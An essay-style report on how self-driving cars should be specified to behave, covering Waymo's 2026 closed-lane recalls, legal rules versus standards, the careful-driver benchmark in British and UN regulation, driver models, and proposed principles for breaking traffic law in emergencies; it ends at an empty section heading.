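Closed freeway lanes exposed faults in more parts of the specification. The dates and numbers for the spring come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and those for the autumn come from a second recall filing, which Rivers (2026) describes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

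| Date in 2026 | Incidents | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | Did the same in Phoenix |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered closed freeway lanes |

In Phoenix, the fault was that the cars did not recognise the signs that closed the ramps. Road crews had planned these closures, so Waymo could in principle have known about them from a schedule before any camera detected a sign. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures.

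The seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones that marked a closure in the next lane. According to the filing, the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If it didn't recognise the closure, it needs better evidence, but better cameras would not help if it recognised the closure and entered anyway to avoid another hazard. The filing doesn't specify how many of the seven cars had each fault.

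Software will classify a coned-off lane as closed only if it treats the whole row of cones as a boundary. Federal guidance allows crews to space cones up to 130 feet (40 metres) apart along a lane with a 65 mph limit, so software that treats each cone only as an obstacle will find plenty of room to drive between two of them.

If the planner only penalizes entering a closed lane, the car will enter one whenever the penalty for staying behind an erratic truck is higher. A hard constraint would prevent that, but it would also prevent the car from swerving into an empty closed lane to escape a pile-up. A better rule lets the car enter a closed lane only to avoid a crash that it can't avoid by braking or any other means, and only if it can see that no workers are there.

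Once inside, the cars could continue "at speed", according to the filing. One passenger told CBS News that in May his Waymo sped up in a construction zone with signs and flashing lights, and that police chased it. A driver who strays into roadworks by mistake would normally slow down after noticing the cones and machinery, but the cars seem to have had no adequate fallback of this kind.

The June recall covered 3,871 driving systems. According to NHTSA, Waymo's remedy improves recognition of construction zones and ranks them more appropriately against other hazards. It also slows the car when the software detects that it may be in a construction zone, which is valuable because the car can slow before the software is certain. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote assistance do more to help a car that has entered a zone.

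Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and finished by 29 June. It began returning to freeways on 25 June. Public rides followed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

The incursions resumed in the autumn. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* gives both dates, citing a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

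Press accounts of the second recall, 26E086, suggest that recognition failed again. Tiền Phong reports that the cars in the eight earlier incidents did not correctly identify lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. NHTSA's July letter to developers had already listed cones among the things driverless cars failed to respond to. The fallback also appears to have failed, because the recall concerns cars that may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. None of these accounts mentions misplaced priorities. They also don't establish whether the June update failed or the cars met kinds of closure that it did not address.

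The counts also don't show whether the update helped. Waymo's filings list thirteen incidents in April and May and eleven between 1 October and 9 November, but don't give the number of freeway miles for either period. Waymo had meanwhile added freeway service in Austin and expanded its service area in California, so the cars may have passed many more closures in the autumn. These figures are consistent with either a lower incident rate or no improvement.

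The Straits Times reports that Waymo attributed the closed-lane recall to "unusual circumstances". Lane closures happen on freeways every night, and eleven incursions in forty days are too many for the situation itself to count as a surprise, though some detail of the layouts may have been unusual.

### Keeping the car away instead

A company that can't yet specify the right behaviour, or can't get its cars to follow the specification, can shrink the operational design domain so that the cars avoid the situation. For example, a car that never uses freeways doesn't need to recognise a closed freeway lane. Waymo shrank its domain after the Phoenix incidents, after those in the Bay Area, and again in November. Such a restriction can take effect within a day, while a software change needs design and testing.

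But the car or the company needs evidence to tell when a restriction applies. A map is enough for "stay off freeways", but "stay off freeways where a lane is closed" also requires knowing which lanes are closed, either from a schedule that may be wrong or from the same sensors that missed the cones.

On 6 November, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive so that they would be less likely to enter closed lanes, according to Tiền Phong. Three cars entered closed lanes three days later, so the first restriction evidently had not kept the cars away from all closures. Waymo added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November, and by then the interim remedy covered all 4,488 vehicles in the recall.

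On 11 November, California's DMV went further and barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state. It cited "an imminent hazard to public safety" from vehicles repeatedly driving into zones where people were working. CBS News reports that the DMV noted the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May incidents. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other US markets too.

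A complete ban on freeway trips is easy to apply and protects road workers, but it moves trips onto city streets, where cars meet more pedestrians and cross traffic. Among human drivers, freeways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. A ban could increase some risks while removing another, though it may still be worthwhile while cars keep entering places where people work on foot. It also gives the company fewer chances to learn how its cars handle closures. Waymo said it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel, which would preserve some of that experience.

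Companies cannot avoid hand signals in the same way, because police direct traffic on every kind of street, including after crashes, during power cuts and outside stadiums. A company could keep its cars away from a football match it knows about, but it could avoid every officer only if its cars stopped driving. The freeway ban is also temporary. Before the DMV will consider lifting it, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, which it cannot do by keeping the cars away from them.

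## Rules, principles and the careful human driver

The rule "stay stopped until released" works when an officer is hidden behind a truck, but it doesn't help in situations its author never considered. A principle, which lawyers often call a standard, can also apply to those situations. The most widely used standard for self-driving cars is that they should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

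### Unclear cases in any rule

In 1958, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a family car, but the dictionary definition of "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of rules "open texture" and gave two causes. People who write a rule cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want to happen in the combinations they missed. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have weighed the quiet against a child's pleasure in a toy car.

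The second cause limits what better sensors can achieve. Suppose the rule is "do not enter a lane closed by cones", and a road crew has driven away, leaving two cones behind. The car may detect both cones perfectly and still be unable to determine whether the lane is closed, because nobody defined when a closure ends.

Rules can also go wrong when their words are clear. Lon Fuller of Harvard answered Hart with the example of people who want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but the reasons for the ban hardly apply to it. A similar problem arises when a car follows a lorry carrying new stop signs to a building site, one of them facing backwards. The sign is genuine and the car can recognise it, but stopping for it would be pointless and might cause a crash.

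A careful driver would ignore the sign on the lorry, and would look for workers and barriers before passing the stray cones. A standard based on such a driver can settle both cases because it allows for reasons that the rule left out. But nobody can look up the answer in advance, and two careful drivers might treat the cones differently.

### What rules and standards cost

Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor and economist, compared the costs of rules and standards in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Lawmakers have to work out the content of a rule before anyone acts on it. For example, they have to study roads and speeds before setting a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on "excessive speed", takes almost no effort to write, but every driver then has to work out what it requires, and a court has to do so again after a crash.

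Suppose a rule costs *F*ᵣ to create and *a*ᵣ each time someone applies it, while a standard costs *F*ₛ and *a*ₛ. The rule is cheaper overall when the number of occasions, *n*, is large enough that

*n* > (*F*ᵣ − *F*ₛ) / (*a*ₛ − *a*ᵣ)

So frequent events favour rules and rare ones favour standards.

Rules are worth writing for many events that human drivers sensibly leave to judgement, because a fleet meets those events far more often than a single driver does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends $500,000 to specify and test a rule for one kind of event, and that the rule reduces the cost of the car's mistakes by an average of $2,000 per event compared with relying on its general driving ability. The rule pays for itself after 250 events. If the event happens once in a million miles, a single driver would take about 19,000 years to meet it 250 times, while Waymo's fleet would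 take about 14 months.

If such events happened once in 100 million miles, the fleet would need 120 years to meet enough of them to justify the rule, and Kaplow's argument would again favour the standard. But if each event cost $200,000 more without the rule, three events would justify it, and the fleet would meet three in about a year and a half.

Kaplow's assumption that standards cost little to create fits software less well than law. Legal standards cost little to create because someone with judgement supplies the content later, and a court can spend weeks hearing witnesses first. A planner has a fraction of a second, which is too little time for the vision-language model that Waymo uses to help with strange scenes. The developer therefore has to build the ability to apply a standard into the planner beforehand, for instance by training it on examples of careful driving. That costs far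 more than writing one rule, but the company can use the same ability in every situation, and each use costs almost nothing.

Copying the software also makes a standard work more like a rule. Thousands of people told to drive at a reasonable speed will choose different speeds, but cars running the same software will choose much the same speed in the same conditions. The fleet in effect follows a rule that nobody has written down or can read in advance.

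Kaplow recognised that court decisions can turn a standard into something like a rule, because later courts follow them. After a car first encounters a new situation, its developer can do the same by writing down what the car should have done. Kaplow's argument is a good guide to which rules to write first, if the developer counts events across the fleet and accounts for the harm mistakes cause. It cannot help with events that nobody has identified, because nobody can write rules for them.

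### Britain's careful and competent driver

British criminal law already judges human drivers against the standard of a competent and careful driver. Falling below that standard is careless driving, and falling far below it in an obviously dangerous way is dangerous driving. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies the same idea to self-driving vehicles by requiring the government to prepare a statement of safety principles. The government must design these principles to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

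The government published a draft in June 2026 in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation was due to close on 9 September, and the final statement should go before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

The draft requires vehicles only to match careful and competent drivers. The government argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that inventing one would depart from international rules and delay the safety benefits. It adds that a careful and competent driver is better than the average driver, since the average includes people who are distracted or drunk. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that automated vehicles could meet this one.

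The draft has ten principles, including predicting hazards, adapting to road and weather conditions, interacting safely with emergency services and recognising the vehicle's own limits. One requires the vehicle to stay under control even during unexpected events. The government decided against a numerical target, such as having a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early fleets will be too small to provide enough data, and collision figures are available only after a vehicle has been on the road.

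Assessors will instead look at how the vehicle behaves. British agencies have adapted the framework used by driving examiners for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more specific benchmark for lane-keeping systems: a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

Driving tests work for people partly because examiners know so much about people. An examiner who watches a learner for forty minutes can reasonably assume that the learner would not drive into deep water. The examiner could not reasonably assume this about software after the same test, because software might drive perfectly through a town and then continue into a flood.

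### The UN regulation adopted in 2026

The global regulation that the UN forum adopted in June 2026 uses almost the same standard. The draft that the British government quotes requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver" and calls this a general concept.

CTV News reports that the forum voted on two identical sets of rules. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted on the first set, and the vote was unanimous. That agreement lets manufacturers sell a vehicle made in one member country in the others without further checks. In the second vote, 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the rules to a 1998 agreement without that provision. GlobalAutoRegs lists the two sets as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26.

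Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News expected this to happen in about a month, but an official of the UN working party behind the rules told the AFP news agency it would be January 2027. The British government also expected early 2027. The vote does not by itself bind American companies. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement then starts its own process to adopt some or all of the rules, and must give written reasons if it decides it cannot.

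The regulation leaves manufacturers much freedom to decide what the careful driver would do. It relies less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the company's safety management, monitoring of cars in service and a safety case, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unreasonable risk. Proposed guidance would let a manufacturer compare its car with a reference driver, assess the car's behaviour, or both, as long as it explains its method. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* states that no approach is presumed better.

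This flexibility suits a standard meant for many countries and kinds of vehicle, but two manufacturers could meet it by imagining quite different drivers. Approval authorities will have to judge each manufacturer's explanation. In a paper for an October 2026 meeting, Britain pointed out that the regulation has no specific provisions for assessing some of its requirements.

### Drivership

A driver can be at fault under a standard even where no rule exists. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) begins with Henry Bliss, who was killed by a car in New York in 1899 as he got off a streetcar. A parked truck had left the car little room. The driver broke no traffic law, since the city had no traffic code until 1903. But he could arguably have expected passengers to step off a streetcar and slowed down before entering the gap.

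Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, four of whom work at Waymo and three at universities, call good driving "drivership". They define it by what road users expect of one another, and separate three kinds of expectation:

- Empirical expectations are beliefs about what other drivers will do, based on experience.
- Normative expectations are beliefs about what other drivers ought to do.
- Furtherance expectations concern what drivers could do to keep improving road transport.

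Drivership consists mainly of normative expectations, or how people think a vehicle ought to behave, within what is physically and technically possible. On a freeway with a 65 mph limit, people may expect most traffic to do 72 and still think it ought to do 65. A car that detects a queue beyond the next bend could slow early to warn the drivers behind, though nobody expects a human driver to see that far. Drivership also covers considerate behaviour that has no clear effect on safety.

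This approach has an advantage over the careful-driver standard, because people can reasonably expect a machine to do things that no human driver can. But it gives engineers little they can program into a planner. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues likewise consider principles such as those in ISO 39003, an international standard that calls for vehicles to show "respect and kindness" to other road users, admirable but of little practical use. Sorting expectations into three kinds clarifies what people disagree about, but somebody still has to decide which expectations are fair, and a company that decides this for its own cars has an interest in the answer.

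### The driver models in UN Regulation 157

To compare a car with a careful driver in a test, engineers need to know what that driver would have done at each moment. They use a driver model, a small program that simulates the driver's responses. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains that these models are attractive partly because it is so hard to prove that a system has reached a target accident rate.

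UN Regulation 157, on lane-keeping systems, contains two models of a careful human driver. The first comes from Japan's car manufacturers and uses fixed delays. When another car cuts in, the simulated driver starts to assess the risk once that car has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess it and 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to a hard deceleration of about 7.6 metres per second squared.

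Suppose the simulated driver is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour and a car cuts in front at 70. The gap shrinks by 8.3 metres every second until the driver brakes.

| Stage | Duration | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the risk and starting to brake | 1.15 seconds | 9.6 metres |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 seconds | 4.5 metres |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.8 seconds | 2.4 metres |
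| Total | 2.55 seconds | 16.5 metres |

On this model, a collision is preventable if the gap is more than 16.5 metres when the other car starts to move across. More than half of that distance comes from the human delay. A machine that started braking after 0.2 seconds would need only 8.6 metres.

The second model, the fuzzy safety model, continually calculates a danger rating from 0 to 1 and brakes in proportion to it, rather than only at a fixed trigger. It brakes gently when the gap is uncomfortable and hard when a collision is imminent.

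The two models describe different drivers. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) simulated both in 38 near-crashes from an American study that had recorded ordinary people driving. In each one, another vehicle had cut in and the real driver had avoided a collision. The Japanese model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three cases. The fuzzy model braked much earlier than the real drivers, possibly because it reacted too strongly to small sideways movements.

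A regulator who relied on the first model could therefore excuse a crash that an ordinary driver had avoided. The second model sets a stricter test, but it could also make needless braking look like careful driving. The comparison is somewhat biased against the first model, because a collection of near-crashes excludes drivers who crashed. Still, a driver described as competent ought to be able to avoid the crashes that these drivers avoided.

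Simplifying a scenario can also change the result of an assessment. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* ran driver models in traffic situations as recorded and again in the simplified form used by the regulation. How much the results differed depended on the model and the type of scenario.

### Waymo's always-attentive driver

Waymo compares its cars with a simulated driver called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Waymo (2022) says it uses this comparison to evaluate new software releases.

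According to The Robot Report, the NIEON model measures a driver's response time from the moment something surprises them, and that time varies with how the situation develops. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes the underlying theory that drivers constantly predict what others will do and respond as evidence against a prediction accumulates.

Suppose a car on a side street is approaching a red light. At 60 metres from the light it is moving normally, and an observer might be 99% sure it will stop. At 40 metres it has not slowed down, and the observer is 80% sure. At 20 metres it is going too fast to stop, and the observer is only 5% sure. The danger builds gradually, so there is no obvious moment from which to measure a fixed reaction time. By contrast, when a child runs out from behind a van, the observer's prediction changes almost at once, and a driver responds sooner.

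Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested both NIEON and Waymo's software in simulations based on real fatal collisions. In 16 conflicts that began with another road user's dangerous behaviour, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% and Waymo's software by 93%. Waymo's software therefore left less than half as much risk as NIEON, and it left less risk in all 16 cases.

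These results suggest that Waymo's cars respond very well to other people's sudden mistakes. But 16 is a small number, and all four researchers worked for Waymo, which also developed the software and the benchmark. Outside researchers do not appear to have tested NIEON against real near-crashes, as Olleja and colleagues did with the UN models.

All three models also leave out much of what makes a driver careful. They cover how a driver responds once a conflict has begun, but a careful driver would have slowed down before anyone stepped off the streetcar. They don't cover an officer's hand signal or a flooded street either. A car could outperform all three models and still make the mistakes that led to Waymo's recalls in 2026.

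### Which human?

Drivers and the people who judge them differ from place to place. TNO's *Competent Human Drivers Models for Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2025), from a Dutch research organisation, notes that the importance of politeness, comfort and short journeys varies with the local population. A gap between cars that seems normal in central Rome might alarm drivers in a quiet Scottish town.

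The British draft requires any human data to come from comparable places and to represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This requirement is reasonable for ordinary driving, where there are plenty of recordings, but much harder to meet for rare events. A researcher might find only a handful of recordings of British drivers approaching a flooded road, and would then have to discard those in which the driver made a careless choice. Someone would therefore have to decide which choices were careless before using the data to define careful driving.

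### Abilities that people lack

A self-driving car can look in every direction at once, measure distances precisely and drive all night without tiring. If it only has to match a human driver, it may be excused for a crash that it could easily have avoided. In its comments on draft EU rules, the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, called for the required level of safety to rise over time and for regular reviews of the minimum.

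The law of negligence suggests a different answer. American courts take a person's exceptional skill into account, so a racing driver who could have steered out of a skid may have to use that skill. By analogy, a self-driving car should be compared with a careful driver who has the car's sensors and reaction time. UN Regulation 157 partly applies this standard by requiring a system to avoid any collision it safely can, even if the driver models would not have avoided it. But no such driver exists, so nobody can record how one drives. Companies responding to the British government similarly objected that a standard above careful and competent would be impossible to measure.

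People also have abilities that cars lack. A driver can often tell immediately that a man in the road is confused, or that a shout is a warning. A car that cannot do this should not be held to a lower standard. A person who sees poorly at night has to drive more slowly in the dark or stay at home, and a car that cannot tell when pedestrians are confused should likewise leave pedestrians more room.

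### Situations no human has met

No human driver has had to decide what to do when a stranger puts a traffic cone on the bonnet to disable the car's software, so recordings of human driving cannot provide a benchmark for such events. But the standard is what a careful driver would do, and people can reason about that from familiar aims, such as not hurting the stranger and not leaving passengers stranded in traffic. Courts regularly reason this way, but today's driver models cannot, because each handles only the kinds of conflict its designers built it for.

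The law also makes allowances for drivers who face something unexpected. Under the sudden emergency doctrine, which many American states recognise, a driver is not negligent merely because a calmer person would have chosen better. The driver must not have created the emergency and must have acted reasonably under the pressure. In *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation* (1941), a New York court excused a taxi driver who jumped from his moving cab to escape an armed robber, although the cab then hit a mother and her two children. Some states no longer treat this as a separate doctrine, because courts already consider the circumstances when they apply the ordinary test of reasonable care. Colorado abandoned it in 2013 in a case about an icy road.

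Fear and lack of time justify the allowance for human drivers, and neither applies to engineers who plan the car's response months earlier. They can still defend a crash by showing that no car could have stopped in the distance available. The first model in UN Regulation 157 sets a more lenient standard, because its 1.15-second delay allows a machine to react as slowly as a human.

A developer also cannot use an emergency as an excuse if its own software created that emergency. Uber's test car in Tempe detected the pedestrian early enough to stop, so any shortage of time at the end resulted largely from its design.

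When nobody foresaw a situation, a developer can argue more convincingly that, given what it knew, no reasonable team would have prepared a specific response, and that the car's general response was sensible. As with the newly invented scooter, this argument weakens once the fleet has encountered the situation.

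## Principles for conflicts between safety, traffic law and other people

A driver who swerves across a double yellow line to avoid a child breaks a traffic law, but few people would object if the other lane was empty. If a car was approaching in that lane, the driver protected the child by endangering someone else. Two careful and competent drivers might disagree about whether that was right, so the careful-driver standard does not settle the question. A self-driving car's software will determine what the car does in this situation, even if its developers never considered it.

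D'Amato and colleagues from Ford and Stanford University proposed principles for what they call exceptional driving, when a car cannot both obey traffic law and meet its duties to everyone on the road.

| Principle | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Keep a strict duty of care to each road user, and never breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another |
| 1 | Set a traffic rule aside only if this is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, no lawful action would avoid it, obeying the rule would do more harm, and the car breaches no duty to anyone else |
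| 2A | Otherwise, obey every explicit traffic rule |
| 2B | Where a rule calls for judgement, read it in the way that keeps the car or other people moving, unless this creates an unreasonable risk |

Under Principle 1, the car may exceed the speed limit to get out of the path of an oncoming vehicle if braking would not prevent the crash. Under Principle 2A, it may not exceed the limit to finish an ordinary lane change, even if most drivers do. Principle 2B lets the car treat a double-parked van as an obstruction and cross the centre line to pass it.

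### When the law excuses breaking a rule

The legal basis for Principle 1 is the necessity defence. A driver who uses it admits breaking the law and argues that there was no reasonable alternative. Florida's standard instructions tell a jury to accept the defence if

- the driver reasonably believed there was an emergency, and had not intentionally caused it
- the emergency threatened significant harm to the driver or someone else
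- the harm was real and imminent
- the driver had no reasonable way to avoid it except by committing the offence
- the driver committed the offence out of necessity to avoid it
- the harm avoided outweighed the harm caused.

Other states word the test differently, and in some it comes from court decisions rather than a statute. The judge in *People v. Morris* (1987), a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, wrote that nobody need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

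Sometimes a driver who avoids a hazard needs no defence because the traffic rule already allows the manoeuvre. Texas requires drivers to stay in a single lane "as nearly as practical". In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), the state's highest criminal court explained that leaving the lane is no offence when it is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. D'Amato and colleagues infer that the same applies to pedestrians and other fallen objects. California's civil jury instructions go further and cite a case in which the court required drivers to swerve, as well as brake, if swerving is a reasonable way to avoid a collision.

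An engineer who relies on such cases has to keep checking them. Only some of the judges in *Leming* joined that reading of the statute. Later in 2022, the same court held in *State v. Hardin* that leaving the lane is an offence only when the movement is unsafe. A ruling also binds only the courts of its own state, and most traffic violations never reach an appeal court.

The necessity defence is an imperfect model for software. Like the sudden emergency doctrine, it is better suited to a person who has to act at once than to an engineer who plans ahead for a whole fleet. The defence may also fail if the driver caused the emergency. D'Amato and colleagues sensibly leave that condition out of the car's decision-making, since a car that has caused a dangerous situation should still avoid hurting anyone, even if its maker is liable afterwards.

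Principle 1 is also narrower than the law it is based on. It excuses breaking a rule only to avoid a collision, but the emergency in *Morris* was medical. A human driver might have a necessity defence for running a red light at a clear junction to escape a wildfire or a tsunami, while a car that followed Principle 1 literally would wait for the light to change.

### Three distances around the car

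To turn the principles into instructions for a motion planner, D'Amato and colleagues define three nested regions around the car, which they call envelopes.

The ride comfort envelope is the outermost one around the car. If another road user comes inside it, the car may have to brake or steer hard enough for passengers to notice. A manufacturer can set the envelope to suit the brand.

The next consideration is the duty of care envelope, the smallest acceptable distance between the car and another person, vehicle or object. Engineers work it out from how hard the car can brake and steer on the current surface, what other people can reasonably expect, and traffic law. It grows with speed and may be larger around a cyclist than around a truck.

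The innermost boundary is the collision envelope. It would follow the car's bodywork if the sensors were perfect, but engineers add a small buffer for uncertainty about where things are.

In normal driving, the planner searches for a path that keeps everyone outside the comfort envelope and obeys the law. If it can't find one, it drops the comfort requirement first. If someone then enters the duty of care envelope but the planner predicts no collision, the car must still obey every traffic rule while it restores the distance. For example, it may not cross a solid line to move away from a car that cut in too closely.

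Only a predicted breach of the collision envelope counts as an imminent collision. The planner then works down this list and stops at the first row it can find a path for.

| | Collision | Distance from the hazard | Distance from everyone else | Traffic law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Avoided | Kept | Kept | Obeyed |
| Second | Avoided | Given up | Kept | Obeyed |
| Third | Avoided | Given up | Kept | Broken for a short time |
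| Last | Made less severe | Given up | Kept | Not specified |

The hazard is whoever or whatever the car is about to hit. In the third row, the planner must also predict that the car will be driving legally again, or safely stopped, by the end of the path. Otherwise, a planner that plans only ten seconds ahead might steer the car into the wrong lane with no way to get out.

If a sensor fails during the emergency, the car must assume the hazard is still there. A similar assumption might have prevented the crash in Austin, where a Waymo car lost sight of a police officer and moved off.

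The required distance from everyone else applies in every row, so the list does not settle what the car should do when every available path breaches it. If two children run out from opposite sides of the road, both are hazards, and the principles do not determine which way to steer. The planner will still do something. Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who co-wrote the principles, makes this point about a rival scheme in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023).

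### A pedestrian steps out

D'Amato and colleagues work through an example on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 30 miles an hour when a pedestrian steps into its lane 15 metres ahead. The car needs about 22 metres to stop under hard braking, so if it stays in its lane, it hits the pedestrian at about 20 miles an hour.

The planner can find no lawful path that avoids the collision, so if the other lane is empty, it goes to the third row. The car crosses the double yellow line, passes the pedestrian and returns to its lane. Nobody else comes inside its duty of care envelope, and it breaks the law for only a few seconds.

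If a car is coming the other way, swerving would bring that car inside the envelope. The planner must therefore keep the self-driving car in its lane, brake as hard as possible and steer within the lane to soften the impact. It does this regardless of how many people are in the oncoming car or how old the pedestrian is.

The size of the envelope determines what counts as an occupied lane. Suppose a swerve would keep the car in the other lane for three seconds, and both it and an oncoming car are travelling at 30 miles an hour. The gap between them would shrink by about 80 metres in that time. If the engineers require a further 20 metres between the cars, the car may swerve when the oncoming car is at least 100 metres away. If they require 60 metres, the oncoming car must be at least 140 metres away. So if it is 120 metres away, the car would avoid a pedestrian under the 20-metre requirement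 but hit them under the 60-metre one.

D'Amato and colleagues warn that too large an envelope can rule out useful evasive action. They don't give a formula for the right size.

### Does traffic law contain the ethics of driving?

The proposal depends on the premise that traffic law and the court decisions around it already define what drivers owe one another. On this view, traffic law is a social contract, and a car that fulfils its legal duties has no further ethical duty to produce the best result for society.

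A good practical argument for having self-driving cars follow the traffic code is that legislators and judges have spent over a century adjusting the balance between safety and mobility, and voters can remove the legislators. A company's engineers have no comparable authority to decide whose interests come first. If the cars follow the code, changing it also changes how every one of them drives, which legislators cannot expect of human drivers.

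The law often sets only a minimum. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, notes that American common law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, even when a rescue would be easy. Exceptions include parents, lifeguards and whoever caused the danger.

Goodall, a transport researcher, imagines an automated car that has stopped in traffic near a crosswalk. It detects a distracted driver approaching from behind at 30 miles an hour. It can pull into the free lane beside it, but then the distracted driver may continue through the crosswalk and hit a pedestrian. If the automated car stays where it is, it absorbs the impact, and its passenger might get whiplash.

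Under the exceptional driving principles, the car would pull away, because it is about to be hit and the pedestrian never comes inside its envelope. This would probably be legal, since the car didn't create the danger. Many people would still think a car with this information should have stayed, particularly if it was empty. Goodall does not claim that the car must always stay, and he notes that most people would reject a rule requiring it to stay even if its passenger would be paralysed.

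The philosophical support is also weaker than it looks. D'Amato and colleagues cite Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1985 article on the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people to a side track, where it will kill one. Thomson argued there that rights can override the greater good, but she also concluded that the bystander may divert the trolley as long as the means of doing so violate nobody's rights. She changed her mind about the bystander in 2008.

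### Can a distance express a duty of care?

Following another car at a reasonable distance is a large part of driving carefully, and a planner can measure that distance. The envelope works less well for duties that don't concern the space around the car. In Goodall's example, someone else's vehicle endangers the pedestrian. Similarly, a car that blocks a fire station's exit might have plenty of room on every side.

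A fixed boundary can also permit one path and forbid another that is almost the same. Suppose a swerve would miss the pedestrian and pass the oncoming car with a metre to spare, but the envelope requires a metre and a half. The swerve would hurt nobody, yet the principles forbid it and the self-driving car hits the pedestrian. A jury in a negligence case could well decide that frightening the oncoming driver would have been reasonable.

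Engineers could reduce this problem by using a smaller envelope in an emergency than in normal driving. In the paper, the distance can already vary with speed, weather and the type of road user, so this would be a modest extension. But a smaller envelope leaves less room for prediction errors, and an oncoming driver who panics might steer into the gap.

### May a car move harm from one person to another?

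Principle 0 forbids the car from rescuing one person by endangering another who had no part in the conflict, so people who drive lawfully can expect that a self-driving car will not hit them to save someone else. Gerdes adds in the Stanford HAI interview that nobody can reliably predict what the people in a crash will do or how badly an impact will hurt them. A car that hits an oncoming driver to save a pedestrian might kill both.

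The rule is stricter than the law it is meant to express. Florida's necessity instruction requires comparing the harm avoided with the harm caused, so it does not rule out causing a small harm to prevent a much greater one. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, and it damaged the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the crew had acted prudently, but made the ship's owner pay for the damage. By analogy, a driver may sometimes be justified in scraping a stranger's car to save a life, provided somebody pays for the repair.

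The rule also cannot cover every small risk. A car that moves left to give a cyclist more room moves slightly closer to oncoming traffic. If shifting any risk from one person to another were wrong, the car could neither move over nor stay where it was. In practice, the envelope, which engineers express in metres, separates ordinary adjustments from forbidden ones. Setting it therefore requires judging how much risk the car may impose on a bystander.

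### Counting every collision as equal

For Principle 1, D'Amato and colleagues define harm as a collision of any severity, so the planner doesn't have to predict injuries or compare the value of lives.

Suppose the pedestrian steps out where the oncoming lane is full but an empty car is parked to the right. The self-driving car could stop by steering into the parked car at low speed. Under the paper's principle, however, a car facing an imminent collision will not intentionally create another to resolve the first. It would therefore hit the pedestrian and leave the parked car undamaged. Few drivers would choose this, and it is hard to believe a court would require it.

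Because animals and falling objects can also be hazards, Principle 1 would let a car cross a double yellow line to avoid a squirrel. That does no harm if the other lane is empty, but the car may have missed something there, and it would take that risk for a squirrel just as it would for a child.

Severity is mentioned again only in the last row of the table, where the car must do what it can to make the collision less severe. "Less severe" isn't defined there. Hitting the pedestrian at 10 miles an hour is plainly better than at 20, but a planner might also have to choose between a slower frontal impact and a faster, glancing one.

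One solution would be to rank harm to people above damage to property and animals, without ranking one person against another. The planner could then hit a parked car to avoid a person in the road. It would have to determine with confidence that the parked car was empty, that the impact would not push it onto someone on the pavement, and that the shape in the road was a person and not a cardboard box. These are hard judgements, but the self-driving car already makes similar ones when it classifies objects, and mistaking a box for a person would usually only damage the vehicles.

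### Minimising the total harm

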